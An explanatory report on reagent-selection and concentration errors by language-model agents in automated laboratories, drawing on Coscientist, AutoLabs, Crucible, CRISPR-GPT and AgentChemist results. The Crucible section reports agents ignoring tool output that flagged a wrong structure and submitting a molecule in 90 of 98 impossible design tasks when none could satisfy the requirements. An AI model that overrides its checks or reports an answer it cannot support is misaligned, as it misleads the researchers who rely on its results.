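# Reagent and material selection errors by language-model agents in automated and cloud laboratories

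## How does an agent's choice become a material in a well?

A laboratory agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a database search, a calculator or an instrument command. A researcher types a goal in ordinary language, the agent works out which substances (reagents) to mix and how much of each, and a robot mixes them. A reagent error is any difference between the mixture the experiment needed and the one that ended up in the container.

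Working systems of this sort date from about 2023. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight et al., 2023) described Coscientist, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4. It chose reagents for two reactions that join carbon fragments, calculated the volumes and wrote the code that ran a small robot. ChemCrow, the agent in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, made an insect repellent and three catalysts on an IBM platform that receives instructions over the internet. In a much larger project, OpenAI later connected GPT-5 to the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company. OpenAI says the project included more than 36,000 distinct mixtures.

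### Liquid handlers and cloud laboratories

A liquid handler is a robot that draws measured volumes from stocks, which are prepared solutions of known concentration, and dispenses them into vials or the wells of a plastic plate. A well is a small cup with a coordinate such as A1 or D5, and a plate often has 96 or 384 of them. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe reactions of 20 microlitres, less than half a drop of water, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. Three machines filled each well at Ginkgo: one added the base buffer and cell extract, one added the DNA, and one used pulses of sound to eject droplets of the ingredients GPT-5 was free to vary.

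A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments submitted remotely through software. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes Ginkgo's public service, in which a scientist submits an experiment, receives a cost estimate and, if the price is acceptable, has Ginkgo run it. People still work in these laboratories. During the GPT-5 project, for example, Ginkgo's staff prepared the stock solutions and loaded them onto the machines.

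### From the request to the well

The steps in between are easiest to see in AutoLabs, an agent system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State. AutoLabs writes instructions for Big Kahuna, a liquid-handling robot that can also heat and stir. According to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), the lab built AutoLabs because a scientist who knew the experiment and an engineer who knew the robot could spend weeks working out the steps together.

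In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) tested the system on five requests. One was for a reaction between acetic acid and four alcohols, with sulfuric acid as the catalyst. The user wanted the sulfuric acid at 0.025 M (moles per litre) in a 2 mL sample, added from a 0.5 M stock in water.

In this case, a person supplies both the goal and the compound name. The model only has to retain the name, and it can ask the user to confirm doubtful details such as purity or the concentration of a solution. When the goal is vaguer, the model makes more of the choice. For example, ChemCrow was asked to plan and execute the synthesis of "an insect repellent", and the agent selected the compound DEET.

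The name then has to lead to an identifier, a code or string that stands for one substance or one item. Examples are a CAS registry number, a SMILES string, which encodes a molecule's structure in a line of text, and the barcode on a bottle. AutoLabs handles this link loosely, since its calculators look up the molar mass by chemical name in a table drawn from PubChem, a public database of compounds, and the model still has to pass on the right name. In an earlier preprint of the same work (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025), a language model supplied the molar masses.

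Once a material has been chosen, the next step is to find a container of it. Software may record that a position holds 0.5 M sulfuric acid, but the record is wrong if someone put a different liquid there. In a large laboratory, finding the right container also requires a search. Boiko and colleagues gave Coscientist all 1,110 sample entries from the catalogue of Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial cloud laboratory in California. A search for acetonitrile, a common solvent, returned all the relevant entries, but a person or program still has to choose one.

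The amount is arithmetic, and the answer here is 100 microlitres of stock per sample. The model can do the sum itself or call a calculator. It then writes a line of this form, with one number for each vial:

`Add sulfuric acid (uL) to vials in Plate 1. {A1: 100, A2: 100}`

Ordinary rule-based software turns that line into the file Big Kahuna reads. A person verifies the steps before anything runs. Even at this stage, separate calls to the language model extract the chemical names from the steps and determine whether each chemical is a solid or a liquid.

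Other systems divide the work differently.

| Link | Coscientist | AutoLabs | GPT-5 at Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | GPT-4, after a web search, from the stocks on the plate | Language model, from the user's request | GPT-5, from a list of available reagents |
| Facts about the substance | Web pages | Table of molar masses from PubChem | Reagent list with stock concentrations |
| Amount | GPT-4 | Language model, with or without a calculator | GPT-5, within allowed volumes |
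| Instrument command | GPT-4 writes Python code | Fixed code writes the robot's file | Fixed code fills in protocols that staff wrote |
| People's part, after setting the goal | Move plates by hand | Answer questions, verify the steps | Write the protocols, prepare and load the stocks |

The division matters when someone needs to find out why something went wrong. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) argue in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* that experimental performance should be attributed to the whole system of model, tools, device control and robot, unless someone has tested the parts separately. By that standard, an error rate from the Ginkgo project applies to GPT-5 choosing from Ginkgo's list, within Ginkgo's volume limits, with Ginkgo's staff preparing the stocks. The same model could have a different error rate in another laboratory.

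### Five kinds of error

The material can be wrong in five ways.

- Wrong substance: the agent names or selects a different compound or biological reagent from the one the experiment needs. Sucrose goes into a culture that needs glucose.
- Wrong form: the compound is right, but the salt, the hydrate (a crystal with water locked into it), the isomer (the same atoms in a different arrangement) or the purity grade is not. A chemist who wants dry magnesium sulfate to take water out of a solvent gets Epsom salt, which is the same compound already full of water.
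- Wrong stock or position: the right liquid is on the robot, but the robot draws from somewhere else. Two clear buffers sit side by side, one at pH 4 and one at pH 7, and the command points to A2 instead of A1.
- Wrong concentration or amount: a saline concentrate meant for tenfold dilution goes in at full strength.
- Component missing or added: an enzyme reaction runs without its enzyme, or the water goes in twice.

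These causes do not correspond one-to-one with what ends up in the well. A command that points to the wrong position can deliver a different compound or a weaker solution of the same one. Two broader terms describe the outcome. In a wrong-substance error, the agent has named or selected a different compound or biological reagent from the one needed. In a wrong-concentration error, the substance is right but its strength or amount in the final mixture is wrong. Published scores often do not separate even these. The AutoLabs measure of chemical amounts, for example, treats an omitted chemical as an amount of zero, so a forgotten ingredient and a bad calculation are counted in the same score.

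### Molarity and dilution

A mole is a fixed, very large number of particles, and the molar mass of a substance is the mass of one mole in grams. Molarity, written M, is the number of moles in each litre of solution. When a solution is made from a solid, multiplying the concentration by the volume gives the moles needed, and multiplying the moles by the molar mass gives the grams.

Dilution adds solvent and leaves the amount of dissolved substance alone. Since concentration times volume gives that amount, the product is the same before and after:

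C1V1 = C2V2

C1 is the concentration of the stock and V1 is the volume drawn from it; C2 and V2 are the concentration and volume of the finished mixture. For the sulfuric acid above, V1 = (0.025 M × 2 mL) ÷ 0.5 M = 0.1 mL, or 100 microlitres. This volume is right only if C1 is accurate. If the bottle marked 0.5 M actually holds 1 M acid, then even with correct arithmetic, every sample will have twice the intended concentration.

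An agent that mixes up two forms of a reagent can dispense the wrong amount. For example, suppliers sell copper sulfate as an anhydrous (water-free) powder with a molar mass of 159.6 g/mol, and as blue crystals of the pentahydrate, which contain five water molecules for each unit of copper sulfate and have a molar mass of 249.7 g/mol. Suppose a protocol needs 1 millimole (mmol). An agent looks up "copper sulfate", finds 159.6 g/mol and requests 159.6 mg, but the bottle on the robot holds the pentahydrate. The mixture then receives 159.6 ÷ 249.7 = 0.64 mmol, which is 36% too little.

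A better database would not have prevented this error, because 159.6 g/mol is the correct molar mass for anhydrous copper sulfate, and "copper sulfate" can mean either the anhydrous salt or the pentahydrate. If 159.6 mg of the pentahydrate is dissolved to make 10 mL of solution, the stock is labeled 0.1 M but is actually 0.064 M. A tenfold dilution labeled 0.01 M is actually 0.0064 M, and every other mixture made from the stock has the same 36% shortfall in copper sulfate. The opposite error, weighing 249.7 mg from an anhydrous bottle, delivers 1.56 mmol instead of 1 mmol.

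### Why a wrong mixture can run to the end

Automated laboratories raise alarms mostly for physical problems. At the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or a starting material running out halts the work and alerts a graduate student, according to Scientific American. Drawing up the wrong copper sulfate solution causes no such fault, because the robot's tip reaches its position, the container holds liquid, and the volume matches the command.

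Some physical faults also get through. Coscientist wrote a valid command for Emerald Cloud Lab to analyse a caffeine standard. The run finished, but its data showed that an air bubble had entered the instrument with the sample. Boiko and colleagues cited this as a reason for automated quality control in cloud laboratories.

Checks before a run examine only the submitted experiment. A schema, which formally defines the fields, types and limits a submission must satisfy, can reject an impossible volume, but it cannot detect that someone filled a bottle with the wrong hydrate. Checks after mixing cover only what the designers chose to measure. At Ginkgo, a plate reader measured fluorescence before the reactions began to confirm that the protein standards were present and the cell extract had been added. This reading could not show whether the magnesium concentration was correct.

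The results may not reveal the error either. GPT-5 was searching for cheaper recipes, so a low yield was an ordinary finding. A well that received too little magnesium by mistake can look the same as one designed that way, and the misleading result then goes back to the model as evidence for the next round.

*Agents and Lab Automation*, a post by Briefly Bio, which sells software for this problem, describes a wrong enzyme amount that enters the protocol while the model is writing it and is then passed to the robot. The post also estimates that if each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole sequence fails about 40% of the time. This estimate assumes that the steps are independent and that errors go uncaught, so a workflow with working checks should do better.

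### What the evidence consists of

Much of the published record consists of demonstrations, in which a team connects an agent to real equipment and reports that an experiment worked. Examples include Coscientist's two reactions, ChemCrow's four syntheses, and *AgentChemist* (2026), in which a robotic platform carried out titrations and weighed solids, running for up to eight hours without human intervention. Getting the right product is decent evidence that the main reagents were correct in that run, but a handful of successes is not enough to estimate an error rate.

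Estimating an error rate requires many real runs, and the Ginkgo project is the one large example. Smith and colleagues report on 480 plates that GPT-5 designed and the robots ran over six months. Their count of faulty designs includes only the faults that somebody noticed, and every author works or has worked for Ginkgo or OpenAI, which paid for the study.

Panapitiya and colleagues built 20 versions of AutoLabs, with and without reasoning models, calculators and self-checks. They ran each version ten times and scored the written procedures against ones an expert had prepared. This controlled comparison is the best kind of evidence on why amounts go wrong, since the versions can differ in one feature at a time. It is much weaker evidence on wrong substances, because the scoring has to tolerate small naming differences and can match names up to five single-letter edits apart. "Methanol" and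 "ethanol" are one edit apart, so an agent that swapped them could get credit for the right chemical.

Benchmarks without hardware can test more cases at lower cost. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) reports that an agent produced a successful protocol on the first attempt 97% of the time across three simulated laboratories. A simulated laboratory contains a mislabelled bottle only if someone programs one in, so such a figure measures the protocol's success and doesn't show whether the right liquid would reach the well.

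A few projects mix these approaches. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) combines 294 benchmark tasks, drawn from 98 reference protocols, with laboratory tests in which DNA sequencing confirmed some of the products. Sequencing would detect a wrong piece of DNA, but not a buffer at two-thirds of its proper strength if the reaction still worked.

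## Did agents choose the wrong compound or biological reagent?

Agents have chosen the wrong compound or biological reagent, but the clearest cases come from tests run on computers. In the early laboratory demonstrations, people had preselected a small set of suitable reagents, so the agent had few ways to choose a wrong one.

### Coscientist's source plate

Boiko and colleagues gave Coscientist two palladium-catalyzed reactions in 2023. Both join an aryl halide, a ring-shaped molecule carrying an atom such as bromine or iodine, to a second carbon fragment. That fragment is a boronic acid in the Suzuki–Miyaura reaction and an alkyne, a molecule with a carbon–carbon triple bond, in the Sonogashira reaction. The robot's source plate held one boronic acid (phenylboronic acid), one alkyne (phenylacetylene), several aryl halides, two catalysts, two bases and a solvent.

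Coscientist chose its reagents after looking the reactions up on the web, and about half the pages it retrieved came from Wikipedia. Over repeated runs it never made the mistake of choosing phenylboronic acid for the Sonogashira reaction, and Boiko and colleagues report no other chemistry mistakes. The agent picked bromobenzene more often for the Suzuki reaction than for the Sonogashira, and its preferred pairing of base and catalyst changed from one reaction to the other. This variation isn't an error in itself, since more than one combination can work.

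The reported mistake was in Coscientist's code, which called a function of the robot's heater-shaker by the wrong name, probably because the device came out after GPT-4's training data ended. The agent then searched the robot's documentation, corrected the name and ran the protocol. A misnamed function is easy to find because it stops the program, while a command that draws from the wrong well would still run.

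Chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction. The Suzuki reaction gave biphenyl, which is good evidence that the robot used the right boronic acid. It is weaker evidence that the robot used the right halide, because phenylboronic acid can form biphenyl with bromobenzene, iodobenzene or chlorobenzene.

Much of GPT-4's good record is due to the limited selection of chemicals on the plate. The only clearly wrong choice was to swap the boronic acid and the alkyne, and assigning them at random, one to each reaction, would be right half the time. The researchers had stocked the catalysts and bases for these reactions, so any pairing was at least plausible, and had left out the thousands of chemicals that would have been useless. The result shows that GPT-4 could match the two partners to the right reactions, but it is poor evidence that the model could choose from a full stockroom.

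Other work from this period has the same limit. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes Coscientist and ChemCrow as closing parts of the experimental loop "in a bounded apparatus". *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* reports that most catalysis studies with language models are still proofs of concept that depend on constrained tasks, selected tools and a lot of human oversight.

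### What happened with a wider choice

Because their equipment limited the range of compounds, Boiko and colleagues added a test without the robot. For each of five common reaction types, Coscientist had to find suitable starting materials in a database of SMILES strings, using web search and RDKit, a chemistry programming toolkit. The outcome varied by reaction and by run, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

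They also asked several models to write out syntheses of seven well-known compounds, and scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 3 as the lowest score for correct chemistry. Without web search, every model (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and the open model Falcon-40B-Instruct) got ibuprofen wrong. The models also had trouble with nitroaniline. The obvious method is to add a nitro group directly to aniline, but this gives a mixture containing very little of the desired product. Only the GPT-4 models sometimes avoided this method.

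With web search, GPT-4 earned full marks in every trial for nitroaniline, aspirin, acetaminophen and phenolphthalein, and it was the only system to score a 3 on ibuprofen. It did worse than some of the other models on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, possibly because these compounds are so common that the models already knew how to make them. Boiko and colleagues admit that the scoring was subjective. A low score could also reflect vague instructions rather than a wrong reagent. Still, the ibuprofen result is a useful contrast to the plate experiment, because the same underlying model made serious chemical mistakes when nobody had narrowed its options.

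### Crucible's 14 models

Those models are now three years old. More recently, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, tested 14 models on 1,078 chemistry tasks, with 75 specialised software tools. The tasks include planning syntheses, recommending reaction conditions, converting written procedures into structured protocols and identifying compounds from measurements. The laboratory tasks used simulators or results that other chemists had already measured, so no robot mixed any chemicals.

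The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 out of 1 overall. The table also lists scores for the two task types closest to reagent choice.

| Model | Overall | Recommending reaction conditions | Converting a procedure to a protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.545 | 0.427 | 0.702 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.540 | 0.440 | 0.715 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.531 | 0.427 | 0.698 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.527 | 0.453 | 0.691 |
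| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 0.509 | 0.373 | 0.700 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0.469 | 0.373 | 0.685 |
| Hy3-295B-A21B | 0.458 | 0.373 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.450 | 0.353 | 0.696 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.404 | 0.300 | 0.674 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.401 | 0.313 | 0.658 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.389 | 0.327 | 0.689 |
| Ling-3.0-Flash | 0.380 | 0.333 | 0.710 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.306 | 0.247 | 0.629 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.663 |

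The only OpenAI and Google models tested here are ones that anyone can download, and no Anthropic models were tested, so the scores don't show how the strongest commercial models would do.

Every model did better with tools. GLM-5.3's score fell from 0.545 to 0.239 when Liu and colleagues switched the tools off. This fits the effect of web search on Coscientist, though many Crucible tasks need heavy calculation and would be hard for anyone without software.

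Liu and colleagues counted every answer below full marks as a failure, which gave 9,587 failed answers. They sorted these by stage of research, and the commonest error was different at each stage:

- In design, the agent proposed a molecule that didn't bind to its target as required.
- In making compounds, the agent proposed reaction conditions that didn't match the published ones.
- In simulation, the agent's number fell outside the allowed margin, which accounted for about 78% of failures at this stage.
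- In analysis, the agent found the right molecular formula but assigned it to the wrong isomer.

The total of 9,587 includes some errors that were not wrong reagents. In one case, GLM-5.3 produced ten synthesis routes that all passed the validation tool. The agent then misplaced a bracket when retyping them for submission, so the grader couldn't read the file and gave it zero. In another, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash listed every component and amount correctly but lost marks for two extra steps in the work-up, the cleaning stage after a reaction.

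### When is a different reagent a wrong one?

The conditions task has a subtler version of the same problem. An agent sees the starting materials and the product, and proposes up to ten sets of missing reagents, solvents and temperatures. To succeed, at least one set must match every substance in the published record and, where the record gives a temperature, come within 10 °C of it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, matching the published conditions in 45% of the 150 tasks.

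But each published record describes what one group of chemists did, and a different solvent may also have worked. Liu and colleagues classify well-formed answers that differ from the record as "valid but not the reference". The records also have faults. Software compiled the database from patents and labelled palladium, a metal, as a solvent in thousands of reactions. Liu and colleagues filtered the data heavily and removed 52,940 reactions with conflicting conditions, but filtering cannot show whether an unrecorded alternative would have worked.

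In a route-planning task, GLM-5.3-Flash submitted three routes that differed only in the reagent used to add one carbon atom and close a ring. Only the third used the patent's reagent. If the agent had been allowed only one answer, the grader would have marked it wrong for choosing a different reagent that served the same purpose.

The score can also hide errors. A laboratory usually runs the agent's first suggestion, but the grader gives full marks even if the first nine suggestions are useless and the tenth matches. So 55% is not the rate of wrong reagents, which could be higher. Kumar and colleagues make the related point that, in synthesis benchmarks generally, recovering past results is a different level of evidence from running new experiments.

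Some of the successes are more convincing than the score. In one task, the record listed a protected amine and trifluoroacetic acid as the starting materials, and the product was the amine with its protecting group removed. GLM-5.3-Flash worked out that the acid alone could not remove the group and concluded that the record had left out hydrogen and a palladium catalyst. Its first suggestion matched the patent.

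### One letter in a SMILES string

Crucible also contains errors that are wrong by any standard. MiMo-V2.6-Flash had to recommend conditions for attaching a protecting group to a nitrogen atom. The agent correctly considered DMAP, or 4-dimethylaminopyridine, a common catalyst for this kind of reaction. But it wrote the wrong structure:

- DMAP: `CN(C)c1ccncc1`
- What the agent wrote: `CN(C)c1cccnc1`

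The lower-case letters represent the atoms of a six-membered ring. In DMAP, the ring nitrogen (`n`) is directly opposite the carbon that carries the dimethylamino group. The agent moved the nitrogen by one position, which makes 3-dimethylaminopyridine, a much weaker catalyst.

The agent checked the string with RDKit, which accepted it and returned it unchanged. This only proved that the string described a possible molecule, not that it was the intended one. The same kind of syntax check did catch an error by GLM-5.3-Flash, which wrote `CN(C)=O` instead of `CN(C)C=O` for the solvent DMF. RDKit rejected that string because it gives nitrogen too many bonds.

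Calculating the molar mass wouldn't have helped with DMAP either, because the two isomers have the same molar mass. An agent that chose the wrong isomer would still weigh out the intended amount.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next made a similar mistake while converting a patent procedure into a protocol. The procedure named 2,6-dimethylmorpholine, whose ring contains an oxygen atom, but the agent wrote a string for a dimethylpiperidine, which has none. This time a tool returned a formula without oxygen, C7H15N, but the agent carried on. The two compounds' molar masses are about 113 and 115 g/mol, so the error would have changed a calculated amount by less than 2%, too little for most people to notice.

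The agent had a better method available, since it had just looked up the other starting material by name and received the right structure. For the morpholine, it instead wrote the structure from memory and asked the tool only to process it. In a real laboratory, a search of the inventory for the name "2,6-dimethylmorpholine" could still find the right bottle, but a search for the structure string the agent wrote could not.

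Agents also make this kind of mistake when reading structures. GLM-5.3-Flash read a string for a drug-like molecule and placed one of the molecule's groups on the wrong ring atom. It had recalled a similar drug with the group in the correct place but disregarded it. Its estimate of the compound's acidity was off by more than two pH units.

The wrong-isomer errors in the analysis stage matter for the next experiment because an agent that misidentifies its product from the spectra will plan every later step for the wrong compound. In one example, GLM-5.3-Flash got the whole skeleton of an unknown compound right but put a fluorine atom on the wrong carbon. It noted that an expected signal was missing but attributed this to the data. Its only tool call checked the formula and the numbers of carbon and hydrogen atoms, which two isomers can share, and the tool's output included a warning that passing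 did not prove the structure.

Liu and colleagues found that agents sometimes overrule a tool even when it correctly identifies a mismatch. After a tool showed that its preferred structure had the wrong formula, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next still ranked that structure first and one with the right formula second. In seven design tasks, no molecule could meet the requirements and the correct answer was to say so, but the agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts. Nobody has shown that agents do the same in a laboratory, but if they did, they could choose an unsuitable substitute when the required reagent is out of stock.

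### Real reagents that don't work well together

An agent can name every compound correctly and still choose a mixture that fails. Crucible tests this by asking agents to predict a reaction's yield, the share of the possible product that is actually made. In one task, chemists had added an isoxazole, a small ring compound, to see how it would affect the reaction. GLM-5.3 considered whether the isoxazole might disable the palladium catalyst, dismissed this as "speculative", and predicted a yield of 80%, but the measured yield was 0.5%.

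The models typically overestimated low yields. Among reactions with yields below 20%, only one of 140 predictions came within 10 percentage points. The best model overall on this task did no better than a program that answered 83% every time. An agent that predicts a high yield for nearly every combination can't be relied on to reject a bad one before the robot mixes it.

Familiarity with the literature can even lead agents to choose worse reagents. In another set of tasks, agents had a limited number of experiments to find the best conditions for a Suzuki reaction, including the best ligand, a molecule that attaches to the palladium and changes how it behaves. Triphenylphosphine, an old and simple ligand, gave the highest average yield in most of these tasks. The three highest-ranked models overall, along with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, began with the more elaborate ligands XPhos or SPhos and rarely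 tried triphenylphosphine. These four models scored lower on average on these tasks than the others. Ling-3.0-Flash, which ranked twelfth overall, had the best optimisation score.

I wouldn't call these wrong-substance errors.

XPhos and SPhos are suitable ligands for a Suzuki reaction, and starting with them results in a few wasted experiments or a lower yield.

### Guide RNAs, primers and enzymes

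Agents that plan gene-editing experiments face a similar choice. CRISPR uses a short RNA sequence, called a guide RNA, to direct an enzyme to one place in the genome. A wrong guide can send the enzyme to the wrong gene, or to a part of the right gene where a cut has little effect.

*CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that helps scientists choose the enzyme, the guides and a way to get both into cells. Its language model, GPT-4o, works out which part of the gene matters and extracts guide sequences from tables that CRISPick, an established design tool, has already calculated, rather than writing them itself. Another established tool, Primer3, designs the primers, which are short pieces of DNA that scientists use to copy and check the edited site. For delivery, the model sorts the user's cells into one of seven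 categories, and experts have listed one to three methods for each.

This is a larger version of Coscientist's plate. The model can still choose the wrong item, but it has little chance to invent a sequence.

A good table doesn't guarantee a good choice of guide. In an earlier cancer study, many highly ranked guides cut their target genes efficiently but didn't produce the expected effect on the cells. The researchers had to pick guides by hand for the exons (the sections of a gene that carry its protein code) that encode important parts of the protein. Qu and colleagues tested three systems on the same problem, using the gene BRD4. CRISPR-GPT selected the key exons, 3 and 4. Of eight guides from CRISPick and a second tool, CHOPCHOP, seven targeted exons that the protein could do without. Those seven matched the right gene but would probably have been the wrong reagents for this experiment.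 The comparison covers only one gene, which Qu and colleagues chose because they knew the standard rankings had trouble with such cases.

Two junior researchers, both new to gene editing, also used the agent in the laboratory. One disabled four genes in lung cancer cells, with about 80% of the DNA edited at each target. The other switched on two genes in melanoma cells, where 56.5% of cells responded for one gene and 90.2% for the other. Both experiments worked on the first attempt. Sequencing and protein measurements confirmed the results, so the guides used in the cells were right.

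The researcher and the agent produced these outcomes together. Users can correct the agent at each step, and Qu and colleagues encourage them to do so. If a researcher replaced a wrong guide before ordering it, the editing results would not show the agent's error. CRISPR-GPT also struggled with complex requests and rare biological cases, where a list of standard options is least likely to contain the right one.

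### What a run of successes can prove

Papers on several other systems report successful experiments without measuring how often the agent chose the wrong compound or reagent. *Accelerated end-to-end chemical synthesis development with large language models* (2024) describes LLM-RDF, which divides the work among six GPT-4 agents, including one that designs experiments and one that operates the hardware. Its abstract describes what the agents can do but gives no error rate for choosing solvents or catalysts.

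ChemCrow's four successful syntheses are compatible with a fairly high error rate. If an agent chooses a wrong reagent with probability p in each experiment, and the experiments are independent, the chance of no errors in n experiments is (1 − p)^n. With a 10% error rate, four experiments would all be free of errors 66% of the time. Six would all be free of errors 53% of the time, so an agent with that error rate could easily have made no errors on the six genes in the CRISPR-GPT experiments. A 10% error rate starts to look unlikely only after about 30 experiments without an error, which would happen roughly 4% of the time at that rate.

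Even that calculation is generous, because it assumes that researchers publish every run, that nobody corrects the agent beforehand, and that a wrong reagent always spoils the result. But a run that made biphenyl from the wrong halide would still pass.

*AgentChemist* reports more runs, but they don't test whether a language model can choose a compound. In its titrations, the user names both the acid and the base, and the agent finds the equipment, moves the liquid and reads the pH. The user also chose the sodium chloride for the salt solutions, which the robot prepared successfully in 98% of runs with a tidy bench and 94% with extra beakers in the way.

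The term "success" is also used loosely. A separate set of ten weighings had a target error of no more than 0.12 g. Two weighings missed the target, with errors of 0.13 g and 0.15 g, but the results list all ten as successful.

In *AgentChemist*, the planning agent uses a camera to confirm that the required reagents are on the bench. This check is weak for a titration of hydrochloric acid with sodium hydroxide, because both solutions are colourless and the camera can't tell whether a beaker holds acid or water. The paper acknowledges that the system's vision becomes much less reliable with clear liquids in transparent containers.

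In the titration work, the user asked for "0.1M concentrated hydrochloric acid", which is contradictory because concentrated hydrochloric acid is about 12 M. The recorded pH of 1.06 fits the 0.1 M solution. The wording may just be a slip in translation, and it did no harm because the right beaker was already on the stirrer. But the planning agent copied the phrase into its list of reagents, and the system cannot ask the user to clarify unclear instructions. In a laboratory with both bottles on the shelf, the agent could have picked the right compound at the wrong strength.

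## Why do agents get the concentration wrong when the compound is right?

Agents get the concentration wrong mostly because they lose track of how strong the stock solution is. In the tests that looked at this most closely, language models usually named the right chemicals, but some treated a dilute solution as pure or entered a chemical's name into a calculator without its percentage. The published list of recurring errors does not include simple mistakes in multiplication or division.

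Those tests are the automated trials of AutoLabs, the PNNL system that writes instructions for the Big Kahuna robot.

### Five experiments and 20 versions of one system

AutoLabs can divide its work among several language-model agents. A supervisor talks to the user and hands tasks to five others, which clarify the request, calculate the amounts, assign chemicals to vials, plan the heating and stirring, and write the final steps. A self-check then reviews those steps before the user sees them. AutoLabs began as a single agent, but its lead developer, Gihan Panapitiya, said the model tended to lose track of its instructions as a conversation grew longer (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Inside AutoLabs*). Each agent therefore starts its task with its own instructions.

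For the tests, PNNL wrote five requests and worked out the correct steps and amounts for each by hand.

| Experiment | Task | Main calculation | Steps in the reference procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eight samples of naphthalene in methanol | Methanol needed to fill each vial to 10 mL | 6 |
| 2 | 24 electrolyte solutions with lithium salts | Ethylene carbonate from a 1% stock | 11 |
| 3 | Reactions of benzaldehyde, ammonia and eight other compounds | 3, 9 and 12 M ammonia from a 28% solution | 17 |
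| 4 | 24 reactions between acids and alcohols, then a tenfold dilution | Acid and alcohol totalling 4 M, in three ratios | 21 |
| 5 | Acetic acid with four alcohols, at six reaction times | The same 4 M total, with catalyst from a 0.5 M stock | 15 |

Panapitiya and colleagues used two OpenAI models: GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025. A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. Much newer models have since replaced both, so the error rates below are weak evidence of how a current model would score.

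The models were tested in five arrangements: a single agent on GPT-4o, a single agent on o3-mini, a team on GPT-4o, a team on o3-mini, and a mixed team in which only the agent that clarified the request used o3-mini. Each arrangement had four forms: plain, with calculators, with calculators and a guided self-check, and with calculators and an unguided self-check. Each of the 20 resulting versions ran ten times.

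During these runs, AutoLabs received the same reply to every question it asked: "Please use your best judgment and proceed". This made a large test practical, but an agent that sensibly asked for a solution's concentration got no answer and had to guess. PNNL also tried AutoLabs with human users, with mixed results.

### How to score a wrong amount

Panapitiya and colleagues measured errors in amounts with the normalized root-mean-square error, or nRMSE:

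nRMSE = √[ Σ(X_gen − X_ref)² ÷ N ] ÷ (largest X_ref − smallest X_ref)

X_gen is the amount of one chemical in one vial in the agent's procedure, and X_ref is the amount in the reference procedure. N is the number of chemical–vial pairs. The numerator squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives a typical error that gives more weight to large mistakes. Dividing by the range of the reference amounts makes scores comparable across experiments of different sizes. A perfect procedure scores 0, and a score of 0.03 means the typical error is 3% of the range.

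The best version of AutoLabs averaged an nRMSE of about 0.03 across the five experiments, but individual ingredients can still be off by much more than 3%. The formula pools milligrams of solid with microlitres of liquid, so large liquid volumes can hide serious errors in small weights. In Experiment 2, the liquids run up to 500 µL per vial, while the lithium salts weigh only 20 or 50 mg. If an agent got every liquid right but added only a tenth of the required salt throughout, the nRMSE over 120 pairs (five materials in 24 vials) would be about 0.025. A batch of nearly useless electrolytes could therefore score slightly better than AutoLabs's average.

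A second score, F1, combines the share of the agent's steps that belong in the procedure with the share of the required steps that the agent included. F1 doesn't include quantities, so the underdosed salts would not lower it. The two scores are useful for comparing versions of AutoLabs, but neither measures the percentage of vials with the wrong concentration.

### A 1% stock treated as pure

Experiment 2 required a series of 500 µL solutions containing 0% to 1.0% ethylene carbonate. The ethylene carbonate came as a 1% solution in propylene carbonate, which was also the main solvent. GPT-4o often named the right materials but treated the 1% stock as pure ethylene carbonate.

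The 0.2% sample should contain 1 µL of ethylene carbonate in 500 µL. Each 100 µL of stock contains 1 µL, so the robot should add 100 µL of stock and 400 µL of solvent. An agent that treats the stock as pure requests only 1 µL of it, which delivers 0.01 µL of ethylene carbonate, a hundredth of the intended amount.

The next table extends this to the whole series. The stock volumes in the second column are PNNL's reference amounts, and the last two columns are illustrative calculations.

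| Planned concentration | Stock needed | Stock added if treated as pure | Actual concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 µL | 0 µL | 0% |
| 0.2% | 100 µL | 1 µL | 0.002% |
| 0.4% | 200 µL | 2 µL | 0.004% |
| 0.6% | 300 µL | 3 µL | 0.006% |
| 0.8% | 400 µL | 4 µL | 0.008% |
| 1.0% | 500 µL | 5 µL | 0.010% |

An agent making this mistake would top up each vial with propylene carbonate, so the total volume would still be 500 µL and checking it would not reveal the error. A chemist who tested the solutions would be comparing six mixtures with almost no ethylene carbonate, and might conclude that the additive has no effect.

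If every vial had this error and no other, the experiment's nRMSE would be about 0.38. This error does show up in the score because it changes large volumes of liquid.

If the instructions printed with Panapitiya and colleagues' 2025 preprint were in place for all the runs, GPT-4o made the mistake despite an explicit warning. The instructions state that a "modifier" supplied as an n% solution is a pre-mixed stock, and that the agent should not use the pure chemical in the calculation. Experiment 2 also calls ethylene carbonate a "modifier", so the rule seems written for this case.

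Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini reduced the error in Experiment 2 by 82% for the single agent and 89% for the team. This is a big improvement, but it is less impressive given the same rule about "modifiers", because a model that follows the rule might still make errors with a stock that the user describes in other words.

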